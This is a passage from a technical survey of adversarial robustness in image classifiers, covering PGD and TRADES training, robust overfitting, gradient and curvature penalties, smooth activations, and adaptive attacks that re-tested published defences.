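| Wide, PGD training | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

For the PGD-trained networks, the extra width raised robust accuracy by only 2.1 points but clean accuracy by 7.9. At this budget, width mostly reduced the loss of clean accuracy that came with robust training. It did not help the FGSM-trained networks, both of which failed completely against PGD.

### The 2017 results and later attacks

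The main results were a robust accuracy of 89% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 and 46% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

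The strongest MNIST attack used 100 steps and 20 random starts, and the strongest CIFAR-10 attack used 20 steps. The attacker in the last row had no access to the network's weights. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

They then invited other researchers to find stronger attacks. In *MNIST challenge* (2017) and *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), they published the training code, later released the weights of a second network for each data set, and kept a public list of the best attacks.

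On MNIST, their own 100-step PGD attack with 50 random starts reduced the second network's accuracy to 89.62% in November 2017. The best attack on the list, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%, so nearly four years of work by other researchers had lowered the figure by about 1.6 points. Square Attack, also on the list, uses no gradients and reduced accuracy to 88.25%, so gradient masking cannot have inflated the PGD figure by much.

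On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 47.04% in December 2017. Ten random starts lowered this to 45.21%, and a new attack lowered it to 44.71% in August 2018. AutoAttack later reduced it to 44.04%. Both 2017 figures were slightly too high, but neither collapsed as the figures for defensive distillation had. For these networks and budgets, the conjecture about gradient-based attacks was nearly correct.

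### Other budgets and norms

Mądry and colleagues also attacked their networks with budgets they had not trained on. With smaller L-infinity budgets, accuracy was at least as high as at the training budget, as expected, since a smaller budget gives the attacker fewer options. On MNIST, accuracy fell sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3.

The learned weights suggest why. Training left only three of the 32 filters in the MNIST network's first layer in use, each with a single nonzero weight. Followed by a ReLU, such a filter computes max(0, αx − β), which is zero for every pixel below a threshold. A black background pixel that an attacker raises by 0.3 can stay below the threshold and have no effect on the rest of the network. The protection disappears if the attacker may raise the pixel a little further. This thresholding therefore suits nearly black-and-white images and one particular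 attack budget. Thresholding alone did not make a network robust, however. When Mądry and colleagues built thresholds and similar features into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test image.

No classifier can withstand an unlimited budget. With a budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey.

Robustness to a different norm is harder to judge. The MNIST network, trained only on L-infinity changes, kept quite good accuracy under PGD attacks with L2 changes as large as 4.5. But Mądry and colleagues noted that changes of this size could confuse people too. An attacker who can make a digit ambiguous should be able to change the network's answer, so the high accuracy may mean that PGD missed adversarial examples. This is plausible because the thresholds have zero gradient for every pixel below them.

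*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which concerns training against several norms at once, more cautiously describes adversarial training as giving good robustness in practice, at least against the norm used in training. The geometry gives no reason to expect robustness against other norms. For example, an L2 budget permits large changes to single values, and a network trained at 8/255 in L-infinity was never trained on changes that large.

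### TRADES

Min-max training uses only the altered images, so a trainer can't directly choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two goals by splitting the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean images the network misclassifies. The boundary error is the share it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. A network with 90% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 40%.

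Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

loss(x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, KL measures the difference between the network's output probabilities on the clean and altered images, without using the true label. A higher β gives more weight to keeping the output steady around each image and less to clean accuracy.

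Zhang and colleagues proved that, for two classes, an objective of this form gives an upper bound on the robust error, and that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data set. The bound may still be loose for a particular data set, such as CIFAR-10.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" illustrates the conflict between accuracy and robustness with inputs spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, where the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because every point is within ε of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural and robust error of 50%. But moving an input by ε can change its correct label, so many of the "errors" are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The example shows that a perturbation budget can be too large for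 the data, but not that robustness must reduce accuracy when the budget is small enough to leave the correct labels unchanged.

TRADES reached about 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, roughly ten points above the best earlier defence in the comparison. AutoAttack later reduced the figure to 53.08%. A system based on TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions.

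TRADES can mask gradients by accident. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds:

| Run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

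The network with the higher PGD accuracy is only half as robust as the other. Square Attack reduced the unstable network's accuracy far more than PGD did, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

At these settings, with β = 3 and batches of 256 images, seven of ten runs were unstable. All ten were unstable with β = 1, and none were with β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made the problem more common. It probably occurs because the attack used in training raises the same KL term that training lowers, so a network can keep that term small by making its loss surface so rugged that the attack gets stuck. In some epochs, the unstable network even classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones.

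Li and colleagues detect the problem by using the gradient at the point where the attack stopped to estimate how much further the loss could rise. If the estimate is high, the attack hasn't converged, and they add Gaussian noise to the training images to smooth the loss. Some unstable runs recovered without intervention.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained image classifiers get worse on test images if they train for too long, while ordinary ones can usually train for a long time without losing much test accuracy. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network with PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Its robust accuracy on test images was 56.8% shortly after the first cut but fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the robust loss on the training images kept falling.

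They called this robust overfitting. Unlike the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training, it is gradual, and the network stays robust on the training images. However, what it learns about resisting attacks on those images stops carrying over to new ones.

The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy on held-out images is highest. Under AutoAttack, an early-stopped network from the 2020 study has a robust accuracy of 53.42%, about the same as the published TRADES network. The two networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the stopping point can matter as much as the loss.

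Researchers still don't agree on an explanation. Lee and Chung single out two proposed causes: training settles in sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, and networks memorise training images that they can't learn to classify robustly. They write that early stopping and weight averaging only partly solve the problem. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites theoretical results showing that, even in simple models of data, robust learning can require many more labelled examples than ordinary learning, which helps explain why robustness is hard to carry over to new images.

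### Training for a low probability of failure

Some recent work targets probabilistic robustness instead of worst-case robustness. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for this approach, defines probabilistic robustness at an image as the probability that a random change within a given distance leaves the network's answer the same. The argument for this target is that many applications only need to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level.

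Probabilistic robustness gives up any guarantee against an attacker, who doesn't pick changes at random. Szegedy and colleagues' small MNIST network made no errors under moderate random noise but failed on every image when a search chose the changes, so its probabilistic robustness was close to perfect and its worst-case robustness was zero. A low probability of failure is a reasonable aim for sensor noise and other disturbances that nobody has chosen, provided the random changes in the test resemble the real ones.

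Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, present a training method (PAT) with a proven lower limit on probabilistic robustness. Written out, the limit reduces to

probability of a correct answer ≥ 1 − (average loss under random noise) / (lowest loss at which the answer is wrong)

When the network misclassifies an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss under random noise is 0.07, the network therefore classifies at least about 90% of noisy inputs correctly. This bound applies only to the average, so there can still be any number of adversarial examples as long as random noise seldom hits them.

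PAT alters images by taking gradient steps and adding random noise at each step. It then gives less weight to the images with the highest loss, the reverse of min-max training. In theory, with enough altered copies of each image, the weighted training gradient becomes the average gradient under plain Gaussian noise. In earlier work, training on random noise alone gave almost no worst-case robustness. PAT retains some robustness because, to save computation, it makes only one altered copy per image and applies the weights across the batch.

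The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show probabilistic robustness under random changes of two sizes. These values are often higher than clean accuracy, so they evidently exclude images that the network misclassifies without noise.

| Training | Clean | PGD attack | Random, 0.1 | Random, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
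| FGSM | 87.16% | 0.01% | 88.88% | 59.91% |
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| TRADES | 79.62% | 48.78% | 94.33% | 77.33% |
| PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

PAT scores 3.6 points higher than PGD training under the larger random changes but 13.3 points lower under attack. The two are almost equal under the smaller random changes, so min-max training already provides most of the protection against noise.

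The weighting seems to account for little of PAT's gain on this network. With the suggested setting of 0.001, an image whose loss is 5 higher than another's gets only about 0.5% less weight. Without weighting, the method still reached 79.81% under the larger random changes, so most of the improvement over PGD training came from the noisy search.

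## Penalising the input gradient

Min-max training uses most of its computation to search for the worst image within the budget. A faster approach skips the search and trains the network so that the loss has a gentle slope at each training image, and a small change to the image cannot raise the loss by much. The input gradient measures this slope, so its size can be added to the training loss as a penalty.

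Drucker and LeCun did this in the early 1990s under the name double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence against adversarial examples. Their training loss is

loss(x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓ loss(x, y)‖₂²

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. To reduce the penalty, training has to know how the input gradient changes with each of the network's weights, which is a derivative of a derivative. One training step goes as follows:

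1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss.
2. Run a backward pass to get the input gradient, and record every operation in that pass.
3. Compute the penalty from the input gradient and add it to the loss.
4. Run a second backward pass, through the recorded operations as well, to get the gradient of the total with respect to the weights.

As *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains, penalising the input gradient never requires the full table of second derivatives. For a CIFAR-10 image and a network with a million weights, that table would have about 3 billion entries.

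### From the worst case to a penalty

The penalty is closely related to adversarial training. Let g be the input gradient. For a small change δ, the loss at x + δ is approximately loss(x, y) + g·δ, so the attacker's best move is the permitted change that makes g·δ largest. The result depends on the norm of the budget:

- With an L-infinity budget, the best move is the FGSM step. The loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute entries, or ε‖g‖₁.
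- With an L2 budget, the attacker moves a distance ε straight along the gradient. The loss rises by ε‖g‖₂.
- With an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes, the attacker spends everything on the value with the largest gradient entry. The loss rises by ε times that entry's absolute value.

If the gradient is (3, −4) and ε is 0.1, the three increases are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. In general, the increase is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, written ‖g‖\*, which is defined as the largest value of g·δ over all changes δ of size 1. Min-max training therefore becomes, to a first approximation,

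minimise the average of loss(x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓ loss(x, y)‖\*

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived this for a family of norms. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, added that for a smooth loss the approximation error is of order ε², so halving ε cuts the error to about a quarter.

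Ross and Doshi-Velez squared the gradient norm, which corresponds to a different attacker. Suppose the attacker can make a change δ of any size, but ‖δ‖²/(2c) is subtracted from the resulting increase in loss. If the loss is linear, the attacker's net gain is at most (c/2)‖g‖\*². Squaring the norm concentrates the penalty on the images where the loss is steepest.

### The 2017 tests

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and notMNIST (images of letters). They compared the gradient penalty with defensive distillation and with one-step adversarial training at a budget of 0.3. On FGSM images made to fool other networks, the penalised networks were generally the most accurate at large budgets, while adversarial training sometimes did slightly better at budgets up to 0.3.

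The penalised networks did much worse on FGSM images made from their own gradients. Images made to fool a penalised network also fooled all the others, including those with the other defences. An attacker without access to the weights could therefore train a penalised substitute and use images that fool it. The accuracy tests used only one-step attacks, so they are weak evidence of robustness to a stronger search.

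For two other attacks, JSMA and a repeated targeted version of FGSM, Ross and Doshi-Velez thought accuracy was a misleading measure, because many of the altered images had come to look like the target class. They showed 30 altered images to each of 11 people. On MNIST, people judged the target digit the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images made for penalised networks and 2.0% of those made for ordinary ones. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. An image that now looks like the target isn't strictly an adversarial example, so some of the attacks counted as successful were not really failures of the network. The study was a small pilot, and its main comparisons did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p-values of 0.07 and 0.08).

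Each training step took slightly more than twice as long with the penalty as in ordinary training, and almost three times as long with one-step adversarial training.

### A flat spot next to a cliff

The derivation assumes that the loss is close to linear throughout the budget. Suppose instead that the loss along some direction is zero up to a distance of 0.01 and then rises with a slope of 100. The gradient at the image is 0, so the penalty is 0 too. At a distance of 0.03, the loss is 100 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 2. With two classes, the answer is wrong once the loss passes 0.69, which happens at a distance of about 0.017. A network could therefore have zero penalty and still have an adversarial example this close. It would also mask its gradient, because an attack that starts at the image has no slope to follow.

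Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, included the missing part in a bound:

loss anywhere within ε ≤ loss(x) + ε · ‖∇loss(x)‖\* + ω(ε)

Here ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear prediction within distance ε of an image. In the example, ω(0.03) is 2. A network is therefore robust at an image if its loss there is low, its gradient is small and ω is small. Ordinary training reduces the loss and the penalty reduces the gradient, but neither acts directly on ω.

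Finlay and Oberman's own method does so to some extent. To avoid double backpropagation, they estimated the squared gradient from two values of the loss:

‖∇loss(x)‖₂² ≈ ( (loss(x + h·d) − loss(x)) / h )²

where d is the gradient's direction, scaled to length 1, and h is a small step. For L-infinity attacks they used the signs of the gradient entries instead, scaled in the same way. This takes two ordinary backward passes and was about 50% faster than double backpropagation on their CIFAR-10 networks. Since the estimate uses the loss a short distance away, it also penalises some of the curvature in between.

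However, the distance was very short. With h = 0.01, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image moves by about 0.00018, roughly 1/170 of the change that a budget of 8/255 allows. The method would also miss the cliff in the example, because it sets d to zero when the gradient is zero.

They attacked 1,000 images per network with four methods, including PGD and the gradient-free Boundary attack, and counted the best result for each image. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, with L-infinity budgets:

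| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Seven-step PGD at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Seven-step PGD at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, the penalty nearly matches PGD training in half the time. Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5 points, but it is almost 13 at 8/255. This is expected from the derivation, since the linear approximation gets worse as the budget grows.

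Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the penalty took 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. The penalty raised top-five accuracy, the share of images for which the right label was among the network's top five, from 9.8% to 47.2% at 2/255, and lowered it from 93.1% to 89.7% on clean images. At 8/255, the penalised network's top-five accuracy was only 4.1%. The experiment did not include an adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison.

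They also used their bound to estimate robustness without an attack, but they could only estimate ω from samples, so the result is not a certificate. For the CIFAR-10 network with λ = 1, the estimated upper bound on the error at 8/255 was 55.3%, but the attacks produced an error of 58.7%.

### Penalising curvature

Another way to deal with the cliff is to penalise changes in the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, first measured how adversarial training changes the curvature of the loss. They computed the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, these eigenvalues give the curvature in 3,072 perpendicular directions. A few of them were very large in an ordinary network, and 20 epochs of extra training on adversarial examples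 greatly reduced them.

The extra training reduced how much an attacker gained by taking more steps. When the loss is almost linear, one step raises it nearly as much as twenty. At a budget of 4/255, the ordinary network had 38.0% accuracy under single-step FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

To see how curvature affects robustness, suppose the loss can rise by c before the answer becomes wrong, the gradient has length G, and the largest eigenvalue is ν. If the loss is quadratic near the image, the nearest adversarial example is at least

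(G/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1 )

away in L2, and exactly that far if the gradient points along the most curved direction. With c and G both equal to 1, the distance is 1 when there is no curvature, 0.5 when ν is 4 and 0.25 when ν is 24. The slope at the image is the same in all three cases.

Their method, CURE, adds this penalty to the loss:

‖∇loss(x + h·z) − ∇loss(x)‖²

where z has the same signs as the gradient and length 1. It measures how much the gradient changes over a step h. (GradAlign, the later penalty for one-step training, considers only the gradient's direction, while CURE also penalises changes in its length.) Checking a single direction saves time, and it is a reasonable choice because the gradient tends to point in a strongly curved direction. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43 in the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial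 training, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

They applied CURE to already trained networks for 20 epochs. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under 20-step PGD:

| Network and training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| Standard width, PGD training | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Wide, PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

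The PGD training figures come from Mądry and colleagues, so the networks may not match exactly. On SVHN, at 12/255, CURE reached 28.4%, compared with a published figure of 33% for adversarial training.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested the wide network with stronger attacks. PGD with 100 steps lowered its accuracy only to 41.1%, and SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone, left it at 44.5%. Neither result suggests gradient masking. In a harsher test in 2019, a CURE network had an accuracy of 37.57%.

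These results are compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, although the two seem to conflict. A function can be linear without being steep, and a linear function is easy to attack only when its slope is large. Curvature adds the risk that a slope that is gentle at the image can become steep nearby.

### Penalising departures from a straight line

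The harsher test comes from Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, who searched the whole budget for the point where the linear prediction is worst:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ in S of | loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ·∇loss(x) |

In the cliff example with a budget of 0.03, γ is 2, so this penalty detects what the gradient penalty misses, provided the search finds the cliff. Their training loss, called the local linearity regulariser or LLR, is

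loss(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · | δ\*·∇loss(x) |

where δ\* is the change that the search found. The last term penalises the slope in that direction.

Penalising γ alone limits the slope, because cross-entropy can't be negative. If some change to the input raises a nearly linear loss, the opposite change lowers it by about as much, and a loss close to zero can't fall far. The slope term δ·∇loss(x) can therefore be at most loss(x) + γ, and the loss anywhere within the budget can be at most 2(loss(x) + γ). With a loss of 0.02 and a γ of 0.1, that limit is 0.24, which is too low for a wrong answer. This helps explain why CURE works without penalising the slope itself. Qin and colleagues prove a related bound using a quadratic approximation, but found that penalising the slope as well still helped in practice, especially on ImageNet.

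The search for δ\* needs fewer steps than ordinary adversarial training. With only two PGD steps per image, adversarial training produced a CIFAR-10 network with a jagged loss and 0% robust accuracy. Training with the linearity penalty and two steps gave 44.50% robust accuracy. Training against a weak attack can make the loss so nonlinear that the attack fails, but the linearity penalty discourages this.

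Their strongest attack runs a separate search for every wrong class. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for networks of the same design:

| Training | Clean | 20-step attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

PGD training ranks first under the weaker attack and third under the stronger one. LLR drops 3 points between the two attacks, compared with 8 for PGD training, as one would expect if LLR's loss is closer to linear.

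On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR had a clean accuracy of 72.7% and a robust accuracy of 47.0%. Adversarial training with 30 PGD steps gave 69.2% and 39.7%. On 128 Google TPU cores, LLR took 7 hours and adversarial training took 36. This evidence is weaker than for CIFAR-10, because Qin and colleagues used only the first 1,000 test images, and a separate search for each of the 1,000 classes would have taken too much computation. At 16/255, both methods had a robust accuracy of about 6%, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower. Changes of that size were plainly visible and looked like parts of other objects laid over the photograph.

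### Smooth activation functions

Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it, because their argument requires a smooth loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba found in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) that this choice largely determines whether a plain gradient penalty works.

They started from one pretrained ResNet-50 and made copies that used ReLU, GELU or SiLU as the activation function. The last two look like ReLU with a rounded corner. After briefly retraining each copy, they trained it on ImageNet with a strong L1 gradient penalty or with three-step PGD. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 4/255.

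| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | PGD: clean | PGD: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the penalty but only 1 point with PGD training. The ReLU network's clean accuracy of 16.94% shows that it failed to learn the task under a penalty of this strength, rather than simply making its adversarial examples harder to find.

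A single ReLU unit shows how penalising the input gradient can fail. The unit max(0, wx + b) has slope w when wx + b is positive and slope 0 otherwise. The bias b sets where the unit switches on, but a tiny change in b almost never changes the slope at a given image. A penalty on the slope therefore gives training no information about where the unit switches on. If the unit switches on just beyond the image, it adds nothing to the penalty, but an attacker can still switch it on with a small change to the image.

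A softplus unit, ln(1 + eᶻ) with z = wx + b, has slope w/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises gradually from 0 to w. At z = −1, where a ReLU has zero slope, softplus has 27% of its full slope. The gradient at the image therefore gives some indication of the slope at nearby inputs, and the penalty changes smoothly with b, so training can respond to that information.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* works this out for a whole ReLU network. A penalty on the slope of the network's score has no effect on the biases. With cross-entropy, the biases affect the penalty because they change the output probabilities, but the penalty still provides no training information about the switch points. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) uses GELU for a similar reason. The second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero almost everywhere, so a curvature penalty based on them would vanish.

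ReLU doesn't rule out gradient penalties, since Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks reached 41.3% on CIFAR-10. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training could collapse even with smooth activations unless they used an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate. The choice of optimiser and learning rate may therefore explain some of the earlier failures.

Smooth activations are now usual in image models. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists GELU in the vision transformers ViT-Base and DeiT3, and SiLU in EVA-02 and EfficientNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' main result is for Swin-B, another transformer. The table gives its accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack:

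| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| L1 gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalised network reached 92% of the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy without training on adversarial examples, and it used 63% as much computation per batch. Increasing the penalty's weight raised robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

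This is the most thoroughly tested result for a plain gradient penalty. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered robust accuracy by only 0.02 points, and adding more attacks lowered it by 0.08. Adversarial images made using the PGD-trained network left accuracy at 63.59%. They were less effective than direct attacks, which is further evidence against gradient masking.

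The remaining gap seems to come from how the loss behaves away from the clean images. At the clean images, the two robust networks had the same average gradient length and almost the same curvature. Along the direction of an attack, the penalised network's loss, slope and curvature all rose faster than the PGD-trained network's. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also used a measure from ELLE, a 2023 training penalty. It picks two random points within the budget and compares the loss at a point between them with the value that a straight line would give. The penalised network's average error was about 2.3 times that of the PGD-trained one.

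On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a small residual network trained with the penalty reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% for PGD training. Its clean accuracy was 8 points higher than with PGD training. The comparison understates how far the penalty falls behind in robustness, because other PGD-trained networks of about this size reach 48%.

The direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. In robust networks, the gradient is largest along the edges of objects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B to align the gradient of a class's logit with the edges in the image. The model reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is surprisingly high for a method that uses no adversarial examples and doesn't directly penalise the gradient's size.

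### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers disagree about how smooth an activation function should be for adversarial training. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that gently curved functions largely prevent robust overfitting. *RCR-AF* (2025) reports that GELU consistently beats ReLU, and proposes a new smooth function that does better still under AutoAttack. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that robust accuracy under AutoAttack suffers when the function's largest second derivative is below 4 or above 10. That value is 0.25 for softplus and about 0.8 for GELU, so by this account the usual smooth functions are too gently curved. Low curvature could reduce overfitting and still leave a network less able to fit a complicated boundary. Nobody has tested whether the same range is best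 for gradient penalties.

Other work changes what the penalty measures. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) penalises an upper bound on the whole network's curvature. The bound is computed layer by layer and can also be used to certify robustness. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the steepest slope of any single output. It reports better clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but it measures robust accuracy with FGSM and PGD, and gradient masking can inflate accuracy under these attacks.

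A gradient penalty can be too strong. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) considers networks whose outputs don't change at all near the data. Their logits there depend only on constant terms, which weight decay keeps small, so the correct class can have only a small lead. The paper finds that pushing the gradient towards zero does make classifiers worse, as Ross and Doshi-Velez had found when they set λ too high.

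*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) goes furthest in reducing computation, because it never computes an input gradient. At each training step it finds a few input directions to which the network is most sensitive and penalises the response along them. For inputs with 784 values, removing seven such directions from adversarial changes eliminated about two thirds of their effect, while removing seven random directions eliminated almost none. The method takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps and matches PGD training at small perturbation budgets. At large budgets PGD training is still substantially better, because it can follow the curvature of the loss.

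## How robustness claims are tested: adaptive attacks, standard tests and proofs

The people who design a defence usually also choose the attacks that test it. Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with attacks that it happened to block, but it failed against later attacks by Carlini and Wagner that bypassed the softmax. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, after that defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. The attacker must stay within the threat model but may exploit any weakness in the defence.

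### Nine defences from 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested the defences in all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They left out two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness.

Seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. This is gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence, rather than something a network happens to learn in training. It takes three forms:

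- Shattered gradients: the defence contains an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding, so the gradient is missing or wrong.
- Stochastic gradients: the defence changes the image or the network at random, so the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients: the defence runs the image through a network many times in a loop. The gradient is then a product of so many factors that it ends up close to zero or enormous.

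Thermometer encoding is an example of shattering. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding normally on the forward pass but replaced each sudden step with a smooth ramp on the backward pass, a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Many other defences clean up an image before classifying it, but the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original. For those defences, the attack only had to compute the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing.

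To attack defences that used randomness, researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. One such defence randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros. Its designers had dismissed an attack covering a larger set of sizes and positions as "computationally impossible".

The table compares the designers' accuracies under attack with the new ones. The 32.8% figure includes only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

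| Defence | Data set | Reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Image quilting and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Six of the seven defences failed completely under the threat models stated in their own papers. The seventh, Defense-GAN, replaces each MNIST digit with the closest image that a generative model can produce, and it kept an accuracy of 55%. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the generator can produce, which a perfect search for the closest image would have returned unchanged. Even the 55% seems to be luck, because the actual search is imperfect and happened to spoil some of these examples.

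The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Cascade adversarial training kept 15% accuracy at half that budget, which was close to what its designers had claimed.

Combining adversarial training with a defence that masks gradients can make a network less robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of PGD training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used to generate the training examples, so the network had never trained on strong ones.

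Athalye and colleagues also list five results that suggest an attack isn't working properly:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
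- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The original results for thermometer encoding showed the second of these. Images made for a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen of the newer defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of an undefended network.

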